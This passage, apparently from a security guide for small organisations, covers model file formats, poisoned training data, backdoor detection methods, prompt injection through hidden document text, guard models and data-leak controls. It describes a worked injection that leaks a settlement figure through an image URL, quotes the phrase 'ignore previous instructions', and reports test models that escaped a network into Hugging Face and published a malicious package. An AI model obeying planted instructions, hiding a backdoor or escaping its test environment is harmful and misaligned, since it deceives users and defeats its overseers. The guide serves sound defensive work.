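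The safetensors format removes this danger because its files contain no instructions for the loading software to run. Each file opens with a short index that gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, which the software copies into memory. GGUF, the format that Ollama and llama.cpp use, also stores numbers and labels. A bug in the loading software can still cause trouble, as with the llama.cpp flaw that let a malicious file corrupt memory, so the inference server needs its updates.

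Some repositories include Python files with the weights, because a new model design may need code that the standard software lacks. Hugging Face's library runs these files only if the user turns on its "trust remote code" setting. A small team should leave it off and choose a model that doesn't need it.

The security company JFrog found about 100 malicious model files on Hugging Face, including one that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of attacks on AI systems. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning as a first line of defence against such files. But ReversingLabs, another security company, later described model packages that had got past Hugging Face's scanning. Many scanners check a file's instructions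 against a list of dangerous functions, so they can miss dangerous functions that are not on the list. Nobody knows how many malicious files scanners miss, which is a good reason to refuse pickle files altogether.

#### Chat templates

A chat template is a short piece of code that comes with a model. The inference server uses it to join the messages in a conversation into one text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. An attacker who edits the template can add a hidden instruction to every conversation, or only to those that contain a chosen word. At the law firm, an edited template could tell the model to describe every indemnity clause as standard. This would work much like a backdoor, even though the attacker had not changed the weights.

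Chat templates are usually written in Jinja, a small language for filling in text. Poorly secured software can let Jinja code run other programs. In July 2026, intruders used a Jinja flaw to run Python on one of Hugging Face's servers, though through a dataset's settings rather than a chat template.

A template is readable text, so a technician can compare it with the original developer's version in a few minutes, using any tool that highlights changed lines. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also lists manipulated tokenisers (the files that split text into tokens) and malicious adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model). The team should therefore check every file it downloads, including the small ones.

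### Impostors on model hubs

A safe file format does not help if the team downloads from the wrong account. The review's best figures on impersonation are for "skills", which are add-ons for AI agents. Researchers examined 98,380 skills in two public registries and confirmed that 157, or about one in 630, were malicious. They attributed 54% of the malicious skills to a single actor who imitated well-known brands. The rate may be different on model hubs, but copying a brand's name is just as easy there.

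If a developer deletes its account and the hub lets someone else register its name, an old script that downloads the model by name alone will fetch the new owner's files. The simplest precaution is to reach the hub through a link on the developer's own website and to check that the account still exists before reusing an old script.

A malicious upload can spread within minutes. In one of Anthropic's security tests, which the company disclosed in July 2026, a model read fictional instructions that named a Python package that did not exist, then published a malicious package under that name on the public index. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. A small team loses very little by waiting a week or two before it installs a new model from an unfamiliar publisher.

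### Tampering between publisher and user

The usual test for tampering is a cryptographic hash, most commonly SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different result. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

Suppose the law firm has downloaded a model and the developer's website lists its hash. On a Linux computer, the technician types:

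`sha256sum model.safetensors`

The command prints 64 characters. If they match those on the website, the firm has exactly the file the developer hashed. If even one differs, the download is incomplete, out of date or altered, and the firm should not load it.

A matching hash does not prove that the developer trained the model honestly, or that the chat template in a separate file is unchanged. The check also depends on the published hash being genuine. An intruder who replaces a file on the hub can replace the hash beside it, so Sotiropoulos has the small organisation publish its hashes on the hub, its own website and its Git code repository. The intruder would then have to break into all three. If a developer publishes no hash outside the hub, the team can record the hash of its first download. This shows whether the file changes later, but not whether the first copy was genuine.

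A digital signature gives stronger evidence than a hash alone. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder on the hub cannot forge the signature without stealing the private key, but the user still has to get the public key from a reliable source.

Pinning a version means telling the download script to fetch one exact revision, which the hub identifies by a long code. Without pinning, the script fetches the latest upload, whether it came from the account's owner or an intruder. Pinning also helps if the account name changes hands, because the new owner's repository will not contain the old revision and the download will fail.

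The July 2026 intrusion shows why a hub should not be the only source of a hash. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models got out of the test network and spent several days inside Hugging Face's systems, where they gained write access to some of its source code. Hugging Face's investigators found no altered public models. If an intruder had altered one, users who compared hashes only with the hub's own page might not have noticed.

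A small organisation often runs a copy of the model that a volunteer compressed, rather than the developer's original file. This copy is harder to check because compression changes the model's numbers, so its hash cannot match the original's. The team can look for a version compressed by the developer, or download the original and compress it with llama.cpp's free tools. Otherwise, it has to trust the volunteer as well as the developer.

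### Backdoors learned in training

A hash can confirm where a model came from, but *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that a model with the correct hash can still behave badly. The developer may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports on 72 models trained from scratch to find out how much data an attacker would have to poison. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and their training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the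 trigger and normal text the rest of the time.

Attacks using 250 poisoned documents succeeded at every model size, though 100 documents were not enough. The number did not need to grow with the training data, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

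The result has limits. Users will notice a model that writes gibberish, but subtler behaviour, such as changing one clause in a contract, might take more documents to implant. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a smaller experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. But Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors in earlier work by Anthropic.

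No one seems to have confirmed a learned backdoor in a model outside the laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no public forensic confirmation of one in a released model in the sources it reviewed. This is only weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because they are hard to find, but it is still a sensible reason for a small team to deal with malicious files and fake accounts first.

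### Detection methods in 2026

Microsoft's scanner relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the poisoned examples. It gives the model only the markers that normally open a conversation and collects the output, which may include pieces of those examples. It then tests phrases from that output to see whether they dominate the model's attention and make its responses almost identical each time. Finally, it produces a ranked list of possible triggers. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) gives the test figures.

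Other methods compare a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly the change in the weights affects each token in the vocabulary, and compares the results with those from several ordinary fine-tunes of the same base. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model.

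*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) examines a coding model with a backdoor that made it send web requests to the wrong address. Bulut gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed the coding model's weights, along with a description of what the fine-tuning was for. Bulut also tried a simpler method, running the base model and the fine-tuned model on six ordinary tasks and listing the words that fine-tuning had made more likely.

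In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), researchers planted backdoors by editing a few neurons in models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the edited models, then built an automatic detector from the clues a language model had used.

| Method | Needs a trusted base model? | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | No | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
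| Khilar's token ranking | Yes, and about five clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
| Bulut's summary of the weights | Yes, and clean fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Bulut's comparison of outputs | Yes | 46 of 47 | 1 of 240 |
| Audit by GPT-6 Astra | No | 73% of 114 | 1 of 103, with no verdict on the other 102 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 56% of 114 | 2 of 103 |
| Detector in *Lazare, veni foras* | No | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |

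These figures overstate what a small team can expect. The researchers tested on backdoors they had planted themselves, often of the kind the method was designed to find. Microsoft's result of 36 out of 41 is for backdoors with a fixed output, and the company warns that its scanner is not "a silver bullet". *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor about Harry Potter that had no fixed trigger phrase. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor.

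Bulut's summary of the weights also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of a web address. This is worrying for the rural body, because moving the decimal point in a pesticide dose is a similarly small change. Adapters are a common form of fine-tuning, and the summary caught none of 48 backdoored adapters, while the comparison of outputs caught 41.

False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear in the table. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a detector as accurate as the one in *Lazare, veni foras* would flag nearly 100 clean models for every backdoored one it found. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tests its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as one in five. The forensic tool in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* marked all 17 clean models in its development set as suspicious.

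Model size is another problem. Khilar and Bulut mostly worked with models of fewer than a billion parameters, far smaller than a law firm would choose. Khilar cites TrojAI, an American research programme, which concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

An attacker who knows the detection method can also train around it. Khilar did this by penalising the model during training whenever the trigger stood out in the weights. The method then failed every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that in certain kinds of network an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. Those proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar cites an opposing argument that if a model could learn a trigger from poisoned data, an investigator should be able to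 recover it too.

Simple testing by hand is not a substitute. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes feeding a model's answers back to it as new questions. The method exposed the trigger in about 2% of attempts across six models and never in 200 attempts on Gemma-3.

Comparing outputs is the most practical method for a small organisation. It needs twelve short runs, and Bulut's reviews of the weight summaries, which work the same way, typically took 12 seconds each. Someone who can program could build it in a few days. If a contractor fine-tuned a well-known model for the rural body, the body could use this method to compare the two versions. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor in the well-known model itself, since both versions would contain it.

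### The organisation's own training data

An organisation can accidentally poison a model by fine-tuning it. Souly and colleagues repeated their experiment by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on data that included examples of answering harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000, so a company cannot rely on a large dataset to protect its model.

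This matters most to the legal-model company if it accepts contracts from the public. It could limit how many documents one contributor can add before review, and search for unusual phrases that recur in one person's contributions. Neither measure would stop a patient attacker with several accounts. The law firm is at less risk because an outsider would have to guess that it planned to fine-tune a model. However, its old case files include documents that its opponents wrote.

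Sotiropoulos says the small organisation should require contributors to give a web address and date for everything they submit. The form for proposing a change can require both, along with notes on any manual filtering. These records help after someone else finds poisoned data, though they won't reveal it themselves. If a website's owner announces that intruders altered its pages in March, the organisation can check whether it copied them before or after then.

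### Inventories and rollback

Under provision 7.1, Sotiropoulos wants the small organisation to agree on criteria for accepting outside models, datasets and software. He suggests tools that produce signed, machine-readable inventories. A software bill of materials covers code libraries, and a machine-learning bill of materials, which he admits is still developing, covers models and datasets. These inventories are worthwhile for the legal-model company, whose customers may want to check its components automatically. The law firm can use a spreadsheet with one row per model, listing its publisher, web address, version, download date, hash and licence.

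Provision 7.2 is more awkward because it requires a System Operator to justify using a model that is not well documented, and many popular open-access models come with little information about their training data. The firm must also assess the risk, add controls to reduce it and tell its users. A half-page written record would probably be enough. It could explain that no better-documented model performed as well on the firm's own questions, and that the chosen model has no internet access.

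Provision 7.3 requires an organisation to re-run its evaluations on released models it intends to use. For the rural body, this could mean asking each new version the same 100 pesticide questions and having an agronomist review any answers that changed. The test would catch many ordinary mistakes, but it would miss a backdoor unless one of the questions contained the trigger.

Sotiropoulos advises a small organisation that receives a report of poisoning to stop accepting contributions, check its data, return to an earlier version of the model and test that version before putting it back into service. The organisation also has to warn its customers. The earlier version must date from before the poisoning, which may have happened months ago, so the organisation should keep several versions. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision, so ten versions fit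 easily on a cheap disk.

### How long the checks take

The times below are rough estimates for one model and a technician who has done similar work.

| Check | Time | What it can reveal or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only safetensors or GGUF files | 5 minutes | Code that runs when a pickle file loads |
| Reach the hub through the developer's website | 5 minutes | A fake account |
| Compare hashes and pin the version | 15 minutes | Altered or replaced files |
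| Compare the chat template with the original | 15 minutes | Hidden instructions |
| Add the model to the inventory | 10 minutes | Whether a later warning applies to it |
| Test a new version on the organisation's own questions | 1 to 2 days | Wrong answers and changes in behaviour |
| Compare a fine-tuned model with its trusted base | 2 to 4 days | Some backdoors added by fine-tuning |
| Review a few thousand fine-tuning documents | Several days | Crude poisoning |
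| Prove that a model has no backdoor | Out of reach | |

The checks that take minutes are worth doing for every model. An organisation that uses an unmodified model from a well-known developer can skip the comparison with a base model and spend the time on its own test questions.

Since nobody can rule out a backdoor, the team should limit what one could do. A model can delete or send files only if the software around it gives it the means to reach them. If the law firm's model can only display text, and the server has no route to the internet, a backdoor could make the model give a lawyer bad advice but could not make it email a case file to anyone. The rural body's web page could show spray doses from a table that an agronomist has approved, instead of relying on the model for them.

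## Whether a small team can contain prompt injection and leaks of confidential data

Limiting what a model can reach is also the best protection against instructions hidden in documents. Hidden instructions are a more pressing problem for the law firm than backdoors, because anyone in a dispute with one of its clients can send the firm a document and expect somebody to open it.

### One hostile document

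Suppose the firm acts for a supplier in a contract dispute, and the other side sends a 40-page expert report. One paragraph is in white type on a white page. It contains instructions for any AI system to describe the supplier's claim as weak, and to add an image whose web address includes the lowest settlement the supplier would accept. A lawyer reading the report sees only a gap. The software that extracts text for the search index ignores colour, so it copies the paragraph with everything else.

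| Step | Trust boundary crossed | Condition for harm |
|---|---|---|
| A secretary saves the report in the case file | From the other side to the firm's document store | The search tool indexes the file and keeps the hidden text |
| A lawyer asks how strong the claim is | From the document store to the model's input | The search picks the passage with the instruction and, for a leak, one with the settlement figure |
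| The model writes an answer | From untrusted text to the model's output | The model follows the instruction |
| The answer appears on screen | From the model to the lawyer and the browser | The lawyer believes it, or the browser tries to load the image |
| The browser requests the image | From the firm's network to the internet | Nothing blocks the request |

The search step works with short passages, so the attacker would put the instruction in a passage on a topic a lawyer is likely to ask about. When a browser tries to load an image, it sends the full web address to the site's owner, who can read the settlement figure in the address even if the image doesn't exist.

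If the browser cannot load outside images, no data can leak by this route, however often the model follows the hostile passage, but misleading answers can still do harm. Suppose the search retrieves the passage for 30% of relevant questions and the model follows it 85% of the time. About a quarter of the answers would then be misleading (0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255), and a lawyer who asked ten such questions would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one misleading answer.

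A model that can also take actions may do harm that nobody notices. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attacks had to succeed without any sign in the model's reply. In one scenario, a fake marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

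### Why the model cannot reliably ignore it

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains the weakness. SQL injection is an old attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent it by sending their own commands to the database separately from the data, so that the database never runs the data as a command.

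A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the firm's instructions, the lawyer's question and the other side's report as one sequence of tokens, and calculates which token is likely to come next. Developers can train it to give more weight to some parts of the sequence, or mark where a document begins and ends. These measures change the probabilities, but nothing in the model enforces the boundary.

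David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into using its authority on their behalf. He doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely, and suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

No model has proved immune to prompt injection in testing. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the strongest model and 8.5% against the weakest, and open-weight models generally did worse than the Claude and GPT families. The contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often per attempt.

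Small models can be far easier to fool. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports success rates of 84% to 90% against three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. *INFUSE* (2026) reports much lower rates for open models on a different test, with 18.7% for Gemma 3 12B and 13.8% for Gemma 3 27B. It also found that newer models were not consistently safer. The law firm cannot assume that either paper's rates apply to its own system.

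A model that can detect a prompt injection may still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested 15 models on the same hostile web pages twice, once with a task to complete and once with a request to look for attacks. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the hidden instruction, the same model identified the attack when asked to look for it. This is a good reason to make detection a separate step.

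### Filters and guard models

The simplest filter blocks known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C advises against relying on such lists, because an attacker can keep rephrasing an instruction. A guard model is a second model that screens the inputs or outputs of the first, and it can detect wording that is not on the list.

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared 15 open guard models, including one made by their own company. The table shows six of them. The memory figures are estimates for compressed copies, based on the rule of thumb from Galois.

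| Guard model | Parameters | Memory | English injections caught | False alarms | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 8 billion | 4 to 5.5 GB | 90% | 3% | 72 ms |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | Under 0.5 GB | 88% | 2% | 14 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-0.6B | 0.6 billion | Under 0.5 GB | 87% | 3% | 17 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8 billion | 4 to 5.5 GB | 83% | 3% | 153 ms |
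| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 0.6 billion | Under 0.5 GB | 73% | 7% | 37 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 6 to 8 GB | 66% | 7% | 86 ms |

A guard model with 0.6 billion parameters fits on the same graphics card as the main model and adds a barely noticeable delay, so hardware is not an obstacle. The false-alarm rates are less certain because they were measured on harmless requests in Russian.

False alarms are a serious problem with long documents. A 40-page report might contain 80 passages. If a guard wrongly flags 3% of harmless passages, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag a harmless report 91% of the time (1 − 0.97⁸⁰). To flag only one harmless report in 20, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.06% per passage. Some developers claim rates below 1%, but *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that the developers measured these rates on test data that closely resembles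 the training data.

Legal language may cause more false alarms, because contracts are full of clauses that override or disregard earlier ones, and injections typically use similar words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. The false-alarm rate of Granite, an open guard from IBM, rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three, while Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%. On another false-alarm test, in *Exstill* (2026), two Qwen3Guard models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of the items.

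A guard can also miss nearly everything if the attacks differ from those it was trained to detect. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) reports that Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught about 2% of attacks in one test of AI systems that browse the web. Settings can lower a guard's detection rate too. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a guard that treated any answer it had failed to finish as "safe", which reduced its detection rate to 55%. The firm should treat an unfinished check as a warning and make sure the guard receives the retrieved passages as well as the lawyer's question.

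Attackers who adapt their wording to a particular defence usually get past it. In one study, such attacks broke 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

Combining several defences still helps against less determined attackers. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports that several layers of defence cut the attack success rate from 90% to between 15% and 25%. In another of his tests, a vote among seven different models cut it from 73.8% to 19.3%, but few small offices could run seven models. A single small guard model is worth installing to flag possible attacks, as long as nothing important depends on it.

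### Limits on what the model can do

David C puts more trust in ordinary software that restricts the system's actions. He recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A model reading a report from the firm's opponent should not be able to send emails from a partner's account or search other clients' files, because the firm would not let the opponent do so.

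Two studies compared this approach with prompts and detectors, using small open models that could call tools. *NetInjectBench* (2026) gave three models network-maintenance tickets, some with fake approvals for dangerous changes. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) used 13 tasks, such as writing reports and sending emails. The defences in each row are similar but not identical.

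| Defence | Harmful actions in NetInjectBench, three 7–8B models | Successful attacks in Aljumaily and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 25.6% | 55% |
| Marking the untrusted text | 18.3% | 40% |
| Second call to the model as a check | 10.0% | 0% |
| Blocking tools that are not on a list | 5.0% | 67% |
| Software check of each action against an approval record or the user's task | 0% | 8% |

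A list of permitted tools worked badly in the second study because many attacks misused a permitted tool, for example by changing an email's recipient. In the first study, the list worked by blocking every configuration change, including those managers had approved. The software check avoided both problems by looking up the approval in a separate system that the ticket's author could not edit, or by comparing the action with what the user had asked for.

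In the second study, every attack that got past the software check was on one task, in which the model was allowed to write a status report and wrote a false one. No rule about tools can prevent that, and the law firm has the same problem with misleading summaries. The second model call stopped every attack on Qwen2.5-7B, but nobody had adapted the attacks to get past it. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, it let 10% of attacks through and cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 50% to 37%. The software check raised that share to 71%, because it also blocked the model's own mistakes.

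#### What the limits cost the firm

A firm that only wants answers about its files can have the strongest limits fairly cheaply:

- **No tools.** The model cannot send emails or change files, so lawyers do this themselves.
- **No outside connections from the server.** The model cannot look up a new judgment, so the technician has to load legal updates by hand, perhaps weekly.
- **Plain text on screen.** The interface loads no images and turns no web addresses into links. It can still list the source documents, if the search software writes the list and the model does not.

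Displaying the model's output as plain text is easy to forget, but it matters because cutting the server off from the internet does not stop leaks through the lawyer's browser if the browser is online. The lawyer could still copy a harmful address into the browser by hand, but would at least see it first.

#### Design patterns for models that act

For organisations that want a model that does more, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build one. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

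| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trick it into picking the wrong action on the list | It cannot handle requests that nobody foresaw |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any documents | Change the contents of an email that was already in the plan | It cannot change course because of what it reads |
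| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a yes, a no or a number | Falsify the result for that document | It cannot discuss several documents together freely |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools | Falsify what the reading model extracts | The team needs extra software to pass values between the two |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a short program, which then handles the documents | Falsify the values the program uses | The team has to build and maintain the most complex system of the six |
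| Context-minimisation | The software deletes the user's question before the model writes its answer | Influence which information the system looks up | The answer may ignore details of the question |

Map-reduce would suit the law firm when it has to find which of 300 contracts contain a particular clause. A hostile contract could make its own result false but could not affect the results for the other 299. Context-minimisation would suit the rural body. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to a chatbot that finds the relevant part of a medicine leaflet and displays it word for word. The same design would show farmers a pesticide label's exact wording, though a strange question could still make it leave out a warning.

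These designs can also leak data. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a hidden instruction could not add any action to a dual-LLM system, but it could make the reading model quote private notes in a reply the system was already going to send. Labelling each piece of data with its origin, and having software check the labels before anything was sent, stopped the leak in that example.

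The loss of usefulness can be modest. Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL, a code-then-execute system from Google and ETH Zurich, completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The development work is a greater burden for a small team, and a good reason to do without tools altogether.

#### Human approval

People who have to approve each action get tired and can miss harmful requests. If a reviewer catches 90% of them, an attacker who can cause ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a hijacked model that kept asking for approval, with no software check behind the reviewer. It obtained approval for a severe action in every run. When the system allowed only one request per task and refused the rest, the model succeeded in 17% of runs. The simulation relied on assumptions about how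 reviewers behave, not tests with real people, so the finding that limiting requests helps is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Approval works best when it is rare and the reviewer can judge the request quickly. The software should display the actual recipient, text and attachments on the approval screen, because a hijacked model may describe them falsely. The system should end the task after one refusal.

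### A test the firm could repeat

In *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, Karagjaur (2025), a master's student at the University of Tartu, tested the open model Mistral Small 3.1 with little more than a list of prompts. He took 100 prompts at random from a public collection of jailbreaks and sent them to the model once without protection and once with Mistral's official safety measure, a short text before each prompt that asks the model to behave safely. He then read and marked each answer.

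Twenty-seven prompts relied on images, so he left them out. Without the safety measure, 57 of the other 73 prompts (78%) produced harmful output, compared with 51 (70%) with it. One more produced partly harmful output both times. The six-prompt difference is small enough that a second run might give a different result, but the test clearly shows that the measure was not enough on its own.

The law firm would need to change Karagjaur's test in two ways. It should test its own installation instead of Mistral's hosted service, which he used. It should also focus on instructions in documents, its main concern, instead of the direct requests for harmful content in his prompts.

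The firm could hide an instruction in each of 50 harmless documents to end the answer with an unusual word, such as "pelican". The technician would ask questions that retrieve those passages and count the answers containing the word. Repeating the questions with the guard model on, and adding 50 clean documents, would show how many attacks the guard model stops and how many false alarms it raises. A few documents should instead contain an instruction to load an image from a website the firm controls. If the website's log records a visit, the firm has found a way for data to leave.

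This test would take about two days to set up and a few hours to repeat after each change of model. Even if none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate for similar attacks could be as high as 3%. That limit would not apply to a skilled attacker, who would use different kinds of attack.

### Leaks without an attacker

#### Retrieval across clients

If the search index does not enforce file permissions, telling the model not to reveal other clients' files will not reliably protect them, because the model may ignore the firm's instructions or follow a stranger's.

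The search software has to keep clients' files apart before the model receives anything. Each passage in the index is labelled with its matter number. When a lawyer asks a question, the software identifies the lawyer from the login, looks up which matters they may see, and searches only those. It should check the firm's current permissions each time, since permissions copied when the file was indexed will be wrong as soon as someone leaves the case. Restricting the search also limits the damage from a hostile document, which can leak only the passages retrieved with it.

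Strict separation stops lawyers from reusing work from earlier cases, which is part of the system's purpose. The firm could keep a second collection, searchable by everyone, of precedents with the clients' details removed. Preparing and checking those documents is probably the largest running cost of safe retrieval.

Software faults can also reveal one user's data to another. Moia and colleagues mention a fault in open-source software behind ChatGPT that exposed some users' names, email addresses and payment details. If the firm's system stores answers to save time, it must never give one lawyer an answer it prepared from another's files.

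#### Logs

David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output, and watching for failed tool calls, which may be early attempts at an attack.

Full logs duplicate the law firm's confidential material, so a reasonable compromise is to keep two logs. The long-term log would record who asked a question, when, the numbers of the passages the search returned and whether the guard raised an alarm, but not the text. The technician could later look up the passages by number if the files still exist. The second log would hold the full text for perhaps 30 days, and only one or two named people would have access. An attack that nobody notices for two months would then be harder to reconstruct, and the firm has to decide whether it accepts that.

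#### Memorised text in a fine-tuned model

Moia and colleagues warn that if the firm fine-tunes a model on its files, private text may appear in ordinary answers, including personal details and access keys. A lawyer might ask for a draft letter and receive one with a former client's address in it.

How often a model repeats text from its training data depends on the model's size, the number of training passes, and how often the text appears in the data, so the firm can learn little about its own model from a rate measured on someone else's. The firm can measure its own rate by adding invented facts to the training data, such as "the reference for the Harlow matter is 482916". After training, the technician gives the model the start of each sentence and counts how many it completes correctly. A random guess at six digits has a one in a million chance of being right, so even one success is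 strong evidence of memorisation.

A similar test measures membership inference. The technician takes 100 letters that were in the training data and 100 comparable ones that were not, and calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so the technician uses the probabilities to guess which letters were in the training data. If about half of the guesses are right, they are no better than chance, and this method has detected no leak. If 80% are right, someone with access to those probabilities could often tell whose letters the firm used.

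#### Deletion

A file in a retrieval store has a location, so the firm can control who reads it and can delete it. The firm has to delete the original, its passages in the index, any stored answers and, eventually, the logs and backups. The index needs the same protection as the files. Karagjaur's list of threats includes embedding inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs text from the numbers that represent it in the index.

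Training spreads each fact over a very large number of values in the model's weights, which also encode grammar and other facts, so there is no single entry to remove. Permissions in the weights cannot restrict a fact to certain users either, because everyone who uses the model uses all of the weights. Further training can make the model less likely to repeat a fact, but does not prove that the fact is gone.

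The dependable remedy is to discard the fine-tuned version and retrain from the original model without the file. A firm with 10,000 documents can do this if it has kept the training data and a record of which client each document concerns, but repeating it for every deletion request would soon become tedious. Retrieval is therefore the better choice for client files, and fine-tuning is safer when limited to material such as the firm's own blank templates.

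### What the firm can guarantee

The firm can guarantee protection only where ordinary software makes the decision. It can ensure that the model cannot send an email and that a lawyer's search never covers a matter that lawyer is not allowed to see. By never training the model on client files, it can also keep them out of the weights. These guarantees depend on correct settings, which a technician can check in an afternoon, for example by logging in as a junior lawyer and searching for a distinctive phrase from a restricted file.

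The firm can reduce the chance that a hidden instruction distorts an answer, but not eliminate it. Guard models and marked text will stop some attempts, and lawyers who read the source passages will notice others. The danger is greatest when a lawyer has no time to read a document and relies on a summary, which is also when a summary is most useful. For documents from the other side, the firm could require someone to read the original before anyone acts on the answer.

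Better evidence could change this assessment. If skilled attackers who knew exactly how a new open model worked spent months on it and still could not make it follow instructions in documents, the firm could reasonably let it use some tools. Evidence for more caution is easier to find, because a single request arriving at the test website would show that the firm's system has an outgoing channel. The firm should then keep client files away from the model until it has closed that channel.

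## Whether a small developer can limit misuse after releasing a model

The law firm can restrict its model because the firm controls the surrounding software. The legal-model company gives up that control when it publishes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the company's filters or logs, train it further and pass on the result.

Sotiropoulos places misuse outside the scope of his guide, but he expects good security to reduce it and lists seven types of measures that could help. Access control, logging and rate limiting need a server that the company runs, so they have no effect on copies on other people's machines. Human oversight and monitoring for prohibited uses depend on whoever runs the copy. Only threat modelling and risk assessment remain fully useful, because the company does them before release.

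His examples for the small organisation add more specific measures, mostly against phishing and misinformation.

| Measure and provision | Purpose | Effect once users hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning (4.5) | Trains the model to refuse prohibited requests | Lasts if users leave the model alone, but others can train it away |
| Content moderation (3.2) | A separate filter, such as a guard model, blocks harmful text | Users decide whether to run it |
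| Watermarking (4.5 and 5.3) | A hidden pattern lets investigators recognise the model's text | Users may be able to switch it off or weaken it |
| Licence terms (4.5) | Prohibit phishing and misinformation campaigns | Honest users comply, and others are hard to pursue |
| Warnings and usage guidelines (3.2) | Tell users how the model could cause harm | Still help honest users |
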